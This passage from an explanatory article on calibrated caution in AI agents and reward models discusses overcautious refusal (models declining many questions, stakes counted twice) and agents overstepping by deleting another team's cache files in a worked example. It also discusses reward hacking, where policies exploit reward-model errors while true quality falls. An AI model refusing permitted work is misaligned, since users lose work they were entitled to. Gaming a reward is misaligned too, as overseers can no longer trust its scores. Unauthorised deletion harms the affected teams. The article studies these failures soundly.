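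A model could pass this test by giving intervals so wide that they exclude nothing. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts how many confident predictions, those in which the two intervals do not overlap, match people's choices and how many do not. In its experiments, the model's size and starting point mattered most. The paper suggests that most earlier work would have done better to start from models already tuned for reward modelling.

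No standard method of estimating uncertainty is reliably good. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compared several methods on three preference datasets by measuring the accuracy of the scores that each method rated most certain. Ensembles, dropout (which switches off random parts of a network) and conformal intervals (which take their width from errors on held-out data) generally beat random selection, but their performance varied between datasets and measures.

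Correcting the probabilities after training helps less than building uncertainty into the model. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) tested this for reward models that score individual reasoning steps. Its Bayesian method had an average Brier score of 0.1231, compared with 0.1668 for a rival uncertainty-aware model (lower is better). Three standard corrections, fitted to held-out data, did worse than both on most measures. These corrections adjust equal scores equally, so they cannot distinguish a well-supported score from an equally high one with no support.

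### Signs of too much caution and too little

Developers should test error bars on answers from the optimised policy, because error bars that are well calibrated on the reference policy's answers may not stay that way after training changes the answers.

| Observation | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The reward model's score rises while independent judgements get worse | Too little caution |
| The ensemble's disagreement grows steadily during training | Too little caution |
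| Length or format moves far from the preferred answers in the data, but the error bars stay narrow | Too little caution, from a shared error |
| Intervals overlap even for pairs on which people clearly agree | Too much caution |
| Independent judgements improve when the penalty is weaker | Too much caution |

Coste and colleagues found that, with noisy labels, disagreement among their five reward models, measured as variance, grew about 2.5-fold when training maximised the mean score, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. Xu and colleagues added a second form of caution, a KL penalty, to their pessimistic reward model, which lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%.

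Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a test that needs no training. Developers sample answers from the reference policy and get the reward model's score and a trusted judgement for each. The average of these judgements, weighted by exp(score/beta), estimates how good the fully trained policy would be at that beta.

In the earlier best-of-N example, 5% of answers are correct and score 1, 0.1% are worthless and score 1.1, and the rest score 0. The test predicts an accuracy of 12% at a beta of 1, which is too cautious, 95% at 0.1, and 25% at 0.02, which is not cautious enough. But a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of the overrated ones, and then a beta of 0.02 would wrongly appear safe.

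People should also judge a random sample of the answers that the penalty rejected. If many are as good as the chosen ones, the penalty is too strong. People also need to judge high-scoring answers on which the reward models agree, to find errors that the models share. Requesting feedback only where the models disagree is efficient, but it would miss these answers.

The judge must not share the reward models' blind spot. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges and found more reward hacking with the one that had not been trained on the preference data. In the build-cache example, ten reward models trained on judgements of the agent's summaries could all give the bold action a high score, with almost no spread, and a judge who read the same summaries would also score it highly.

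## How unequal stakes change the rule

When the possible loss from acting is much larger than the possible gain, a system needs more confidence before it acts, and mistakes about that confidence do more harm. An error of a few percentage points in a stated probability rarely matters when the loss and gain are about equal, but it can turn a good decision into a very bad one when the loss is 99 times the gain.

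### The break-even probability

Suppose a system can either act or keep the status quo. Acting succeeds with probability *p* and then gains *G*. Otherwise it loses *L*. The average gain is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is positive only if

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the break-even probability is 0.5. If the loss is 99 times the gain, it is 0.99. In the cache example, the bold action B gains 8 over the status quo under R1 and loses 5 under R2, so it beats the status quo when R1's probability is above 5/13, or about 0.38. In the earlier variant where B is worth −100 under R2, the loss is 102 and the break-even probability rises to 0.93.

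*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing this threshold into test questions for language models. Under the instructions, the model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 9 points when *t* is 0.9 and 99 when *t* is 0.99. This penalty makes *t* the break-even probability for answering.

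Language models have followed such instructions poorly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty in the prompt and found that models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty for an error far exceeded the reward for a correct answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls frontier models "effectively penalty-blind". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews experiments in which models declined more questions as the penalty or threshold rose, but did not switch from answering to declining at the right point. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, declined 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was only 10%, which suggests that it can also be far too cautious. Models chose better when researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected value.

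Training a model with the penalty works better than telling it the penalty. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, models received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. Changing the penalty changed how cautious the models became, and models trained for one penalty outperformed a single model meant to adapt to any of them. For now, developers who know the stakes should set the training penalty to match them or apply the threshold outside the model.

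A threshold near 1 also requires a very accurate estimate of *p*. Suppose a success gains 1 and a failure loses 99. A system that reports 99.5% confidence but succeeds only 95% of the time clears the 99% threshold but loses 4 per action on average. With equal stakes of 1, the same system would gain 0.9 per action. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 consecutive successes, and few developers can run that many trials of a dangerous action.

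### Putting a weight on harm

Minimax regret needs no *p*, but it can take unequal stakes into account through a weight. Manski's rule, which counts both kinds of regret equally, gave the untested answer *c* to 37% of users and *b* to the rest. Suppose the developers instead multiply regret by *w* when it comes from wrongly giving people *c*. The benefit of *c* over *b* lies between *L* and *U*, where *L* is now the negative lower bound. As before, the best share *z* makes the largest regret from withholding *c*, (1 − *z*)*U*, equal to the largest regret from giving it, which is now *wz*|*L*|. This gives

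*z* = *U* / (*U* + *w*|*L*|).

With *L* at −1 and *U* at 0.595, the weight has this effect:

| Weight on harm | Share of users who get *c* | Largest average harm from *c* | Largest average gain forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.59 |

As the weight grows, the rule approaches giving everyone *b*, which is what maximin recommends. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 adds 0.19 to the gain that users might miss, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds only 0.03, because the missed gain cannot exceed 0.595. The share of users not given *b* never reaches zero. At a weight of 100 it is still 0.6%, or about 6,000 people in a million, so this rule is a poor way to handle a harm that nobody should suffer.

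### What a 5% test implies about the stakes

Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, applies unequal weights to decisions based on noisy data. A planner compares a new treatment with a status quo of known value. Type I regret is the expected loss from adopting a new treatment that is worse, and Type II regret is the expected loss from rejecting one that is better. The planner chooses the rule that minimises the larger of

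*K* × (largest Type I regret) and (largest Type II regret).

If the estimated benefit has normally distributed noise, the best rule is a threshold on that estimate. Raising the threshold lowers Type I regret and raises Type II regret, and the best threshold makes the two weighted regrets equal.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reports the weights at which Tetenov's rule matches a conventional one-sided significance test. The weight *K* is about 102 for a test at the 5% level and about 970 at the 1% level. The following figures, in units of the estimate's standard deviation, show where these weights come from.

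| *K* | Estimate needed to adopt | Highest chance of adopting a harmful treatment | Largest Type I regret | Largest Type II regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 20% | 0.044 | 0.44 |
| 102 | 1.64 | 5% | 0.008 | 0.84 |
| 970 | 2.33 | 1% | 0.001 | 1.26 |

A planner who weighs harm from adoption ten times as heavily as an equal forgone benefit should therefore accept evidence at about the 20% level. A 5% test is right only if harm matters about a hundred times as much. That weighting could be reasonable for an agent that deletes files, but it is hard to defend for a change in a chatbot's tone. Manski points out that medical trials conventionally allow a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the status quo and a 10–20% chance of missing a better treatment, with no justification based on patients' welfare for treating the errors so differently.

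Conventional caution can lead to larger losses when the stakes are equal. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes a comparison of two decision rules for a trial with 145 patients on each of two treatments, where success is worth 1 and failure 0. Choosing the treatment with more successes has a maximum regret of 0.01, while using a test at the 5% significance level has a maximum regret of 0.05. The test reaches that maximum when the new treatment raises the success rate by about 8 percentage points, an improvement it misses about 60% of the time.

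Planners who can buy more evidence have a third choice. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) adds a second round of data collection, at a cost, to a similar weighted problem. The optimal first-round rule is to adopt the policy above an upper cut-off, reject it below a lower one, and collect more data in between.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

All these calculations need a list of possible losses. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, study an idealised agent for settings where designers cannot write such a list. The agent assigns a probability to each of many world-models, which are programs that predict what the agent will observe, and what reward it will get, after each action. It also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that the designers already know is safe. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At every step,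 the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds β. (This β is separate from the KL penalty's beta.)
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the models it has kept. Cohen and Hutter call this reward the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world.
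4. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

In a simple case, β acts as the break-even probability. Suppose there are only two world-models, one predicting that an action will succeed and the other that it will fail, and the agent assigns probability *p* to the first. If *p* is above β, the agent keeps only the first model and acts. If *p* is between one half and β, it keeps both and refuses. It therefore makes the same choice as an expected-value agent when β equals *L*/(*G* + *L*), so if the loss is 99 times the gain, β must be 0.99. Unlike an averaging agent, it ignores any model outside the set it keeps, however bad the outcome that model predicts, so designers must consider the worst outcome when choosing β.

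Cohen and Hutter prove two guarantees. One is that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Their other guarantee concerns any event that has never happened before, such as the destruction of a company's only backup. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

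(1 − β) / *w*(twin).

Here *w*(twin) is the agent's initial probability for a "twin" of the true model. The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever.

The proof relies on the twin being indistinguishable from the truth, whatever the data, until the event happens. The true model's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, and the twin's probability stays in fixed proportion to it. If β is high enough, the twin therefore remains in the set. Any plan that would cause the event then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either prefers another plan or defers. The designers never have to describe the event or notice when it is about to happen. This protection for people depends on ambiguity that data cannot remove, which is a problem for most of the rules in earlier sections.

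The bound can require extreme pessimism. If the twin starts with a probability of one in a million, β must be above 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1%. Letting the mentor choose every action for a long initial period can help, since it raises the probability of both the true model and the twin.

The agent is a theoretical model that no one can build for a complex task. Cohen and Hutter say that computing its beliefs is intractable unless the set of world-models is very simple. The performance guarantee holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent will take to match its mentor. Both guarantees assume that the true world is among the candidate models. The safety guarantee also requires candidate models that are allowed enough computing power to detect the event, and it offers no protection if the mentor causes the event. For example, a mentor who reads only summaries of the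 cache might delete another team's files.

The guarantee also applies equally to good and bad events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster will probably avoid causing an unprecedented benefit too. It can still improve on its mentor in more ordinary ways. In one of the paper's examples, one action earns 1 and another earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. For any value of β, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time.

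### What a loss is measured from

A weight on losses has no clear meaning until developers say what counts as a loss. In the cache example, keeping the status quo under R1 has a regret of 8, although it harms nobody. Deleting the files under R2 has a regret of only 5 but leaves people worse off than if they had never deployed the agent.

The choice changes if developers apply the weight *w* only to outcomes worse than the status quo. The largest weighted regret is then 8 for the status quo S, 5*w* for the bold action B, and the larger of 4 and 2*w* for the hedge H. If the agent must pick a single option, H is best when *w* is between 1 and 4, and S is best when *w* is above 4.

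Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two reference points for large losses. The baseline value is the expected reward if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the expected reward of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Formally, these events are independent of the true reward and follow the probability distribution with the shortest description in a programming language. An agent's performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if it is no higher than

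baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal).

A robot that knocks over a vase lowers the value slightly below the baseline, while an agent that undoes everything people have built lowers it to about the orthogonal value.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48-by-48 grid. People want to be near one square and far from another, and their past efforts have brought them fairly close to the good one. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from the progress people would go on to make without the agent. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path chosen without regard to the reward is as likely to pass near the bad square as near the good one.

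In this grid, even an agent that keeps everything as it is would do great harm, because it would block the progress that people would have made. It would earn 4.1 and so be catastrophic to degree 0.47. An agent's effect should be compared with what would have happened without it, which may be better or worse than the present.

Marklund and colleagues use a second example, from the computer game Minecraft, to explain why they reject the malicious worst case as a reference point. A player has spent a long time building a city in a world made of a billion blocks. Replacing every block at random would destroy the city, and almost anyone would call that a catastrophe. But the designer may have a phobia of spiders and dread a city in which every building looks like one. A random world would almost certainly not contain such a city. Only an agent that knew what the designer hated and aimed for it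 would be likely to build one. Marklund and colleagues argue that the main concern about AI is a system that pursues some other goal and causes harm as a by-product, much as people harm animals when they cut down a rainforest.

This matters for pessimism because the size of the worst case determines how cautious a system must be. Suppose an agent in the grid is considering an action that would either raise the value by 1 or reduce it to the orthogonal value. The possible loss is 7.8, so the agent should act only if its chance of success is above 7.8/8.8, or 0.89. Using the lowest value that a malicious agent could achieve instead would raise the threshold, which is justified only if someone might deliberately misuse the system.

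They also consider measuring losses relative to the performance of an agent that acts at random, a common baseline in reinforcement learning. They reject it because its meaning varies between environments. Random actions hardly change a Minecraft world, but in other environments they could destroy almost everything of value.

This definition of catastrophe measures how far average performance falls, so it can hide a small chance of disaster. In the grid, an agent with a 99% chance of matching the baseline and a 1% chance of falling to the orthogonal value is catastrophic only to degree 0.01. Developers who care especially about that 1% need to look at the probability of disaster as well as average performance.

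### When refusing is the mistake

The break-even formula can also favour action. Suppose that under R1 the cache is so full that a long-running job will crash unless the agent frees space, and the crash would reduce reward by 50. Deletion now gains 58 under R1 instead of 8, and still loses 5 under R2. The agent should delete the files if R1's probability is above 5/63, or about 0.08. An agent that always treats the status quo as safe would keep the files and risk the crash.

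*TIAR* (2026), a method for training language models to abstain, calculates the net value of abstaining from a question. If a model would answer correctly with probability *p*, gaining *G* when right and losing *L* when wrong, abstaining avoids an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L* but gives up an expected gain of *pG*. When *G* and *L* are both 1, the net value is 1 − 2*p*, which ranges from 1 for a question the model always gets wrong to −1 for one it always gets right. *TIAR* uses this value as the reward for abstaining, so the model receives a negative reward for abstaining from questions it usually gets right.

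Caution can also fail to prevent bad outcomes. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that planning for the very worst outcome did more harm than good.

Pessimism can also count the same stakes twice. If the reward already gives a failure −99 and a success 1, the ordinary average requires a 99% chance of success. Suppose the developers also multiply losses by 100 because the action is dangerous. The threshold rises to 99.99%, and the system turns down an action that succeeds 99.9% of the time and gains 0.9 on average by the original reward. Minimax regret has the same problem. A possible harm of 1 with a weight of 100 gives the answer *c* the same 0.6% share as a possible harm of 100 with a weight of 1. A harm of 100 with a weight of 100 reduces the share to 0.006%. Conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst cases, can also count the stakes twice.

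This objection is correct if the reward accurately reflects the harm and the probabilities are right. Extra caution then has to be justified by something the calculation leaves out.

### What the calculation may leave out

One candidate is an error in the agent's own model. Suppose the agent's model gives an action a 99.5% chance of success, which clears a threshold of 99%. The developers think there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong in some important way, in which case the action is as likely to fail as to succeed. The overall chance of success is then

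0.98 × 0.995 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.985,

and the agent should refuse. This does not count the stakes twice, because it corrects the probability and leaves the payoffs alone. At equal stakes the same correction would change nothing.

A model can also omit outcomes altogether. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses an argument that Grant and Quiggin made in 2013 for the precautionary principle. People understand the consequences of one option well, while those of the other depend on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will make the unfamiliar option look better than it is. In simplified form, the familiar option is better if

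*m* × *D* > (1 − *m*) × *A*,

where *m* is the weight on outcomes that nobody has listed, *D* is the least by which the familiar option would be better in those cases, and *A* is the average advantage of the unfamiliar option in the listed ones. In the cache example at even odds, B has an average advantage of 1.5 over the status quo. With a weight of 5% on unlisted outcomes, the status quo is better only if its advantage there is more than 28.5. The argument can therefore justify caution about an action with far-reaching effects, but not about every unfamiliar action. It also depends on surprises being mostly bad.

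Optimisation gives some support to that assumption. Christiano (2020), in *Hedonic asymmetries*, argues that errors in a reward are not equally serious. A system that underrates one good action usually finds another that is about as good, but a system that overrates a bad action seeks it out. So the unlisted consequences of the action it picks are more likely to be bad than those of an action picked at random. This asymmetry disappears when there is only one good action, such as the only effective treatment for a disease, because underrating that action is then just as serious as overrating a bad one.

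Irreversibility is another reason for caution, and a one-off calculation can miss it. According to *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping the ability to respond to new information has its own value, called quasi-option value. In 1994 Dixit and Pindyck developed the idea into a general theory in which an irreversible step must meet a higher threshold than the ordinary average suggests.

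A short calculation gives the size of the increase. Suppose the agent can wait until it learns whether the action would succeed, and that waiting reduces the gain from *G* to *G* − *d*. Acting now is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Waiting is worth *p*(*G* − *d*), because the agent will then act only if the action would succeed. Acting now is better only if

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *d*).

The delay penalty, *d*, replaces the gain, *G*, in the threshold. For the bold action in the original cache example, with a gain of 8, a loss of 5 and a delay penalty of 1, the threshold rises from 0.38 to 0.83. If the opportunity will disappear during the wait, *d* equals *G* and the threshold returns to 0.38. The reasoning that supports waiting before an irreversible action therefore also supports acting quickly when the opportunity would be lost for good.

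*Metis AI* says that expected-value optimisation underweights the option value of waiting because it treats the decision as a single calculation. This criticism is fair for an agent that compares only acting with never acting, but an agent that also considers waiting needs no separate penalty for irreversibility.

Waiting is useful only if the agent learns something in time. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves this for plans that can branch partway through. Keeping a second branch open improves such a plan only if, before the irreversible outcome, the agent observes something that changes which branch is better. In the cache example, waiting for more of the uninformative summaries would only add delay.

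Developers can also reduce the loss itself. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) measures how reversible an action is by the cost of recovering from each possible outcome. If an agent cannot guarantee recovery at an acceptable cost, it can ask a person before acting. When recovery is possible, its cost replaces *L* in the break-even formula. Archiving the cache files, which the agent can restore if the other teams complain, gains 7 over the status quo under R1 and loses 2 under R2. The agent should archive them if R1's probability is above 2/9, or 0.22. Deleting them, with a possible loss of 102, requires R1's probability to be 0.93.
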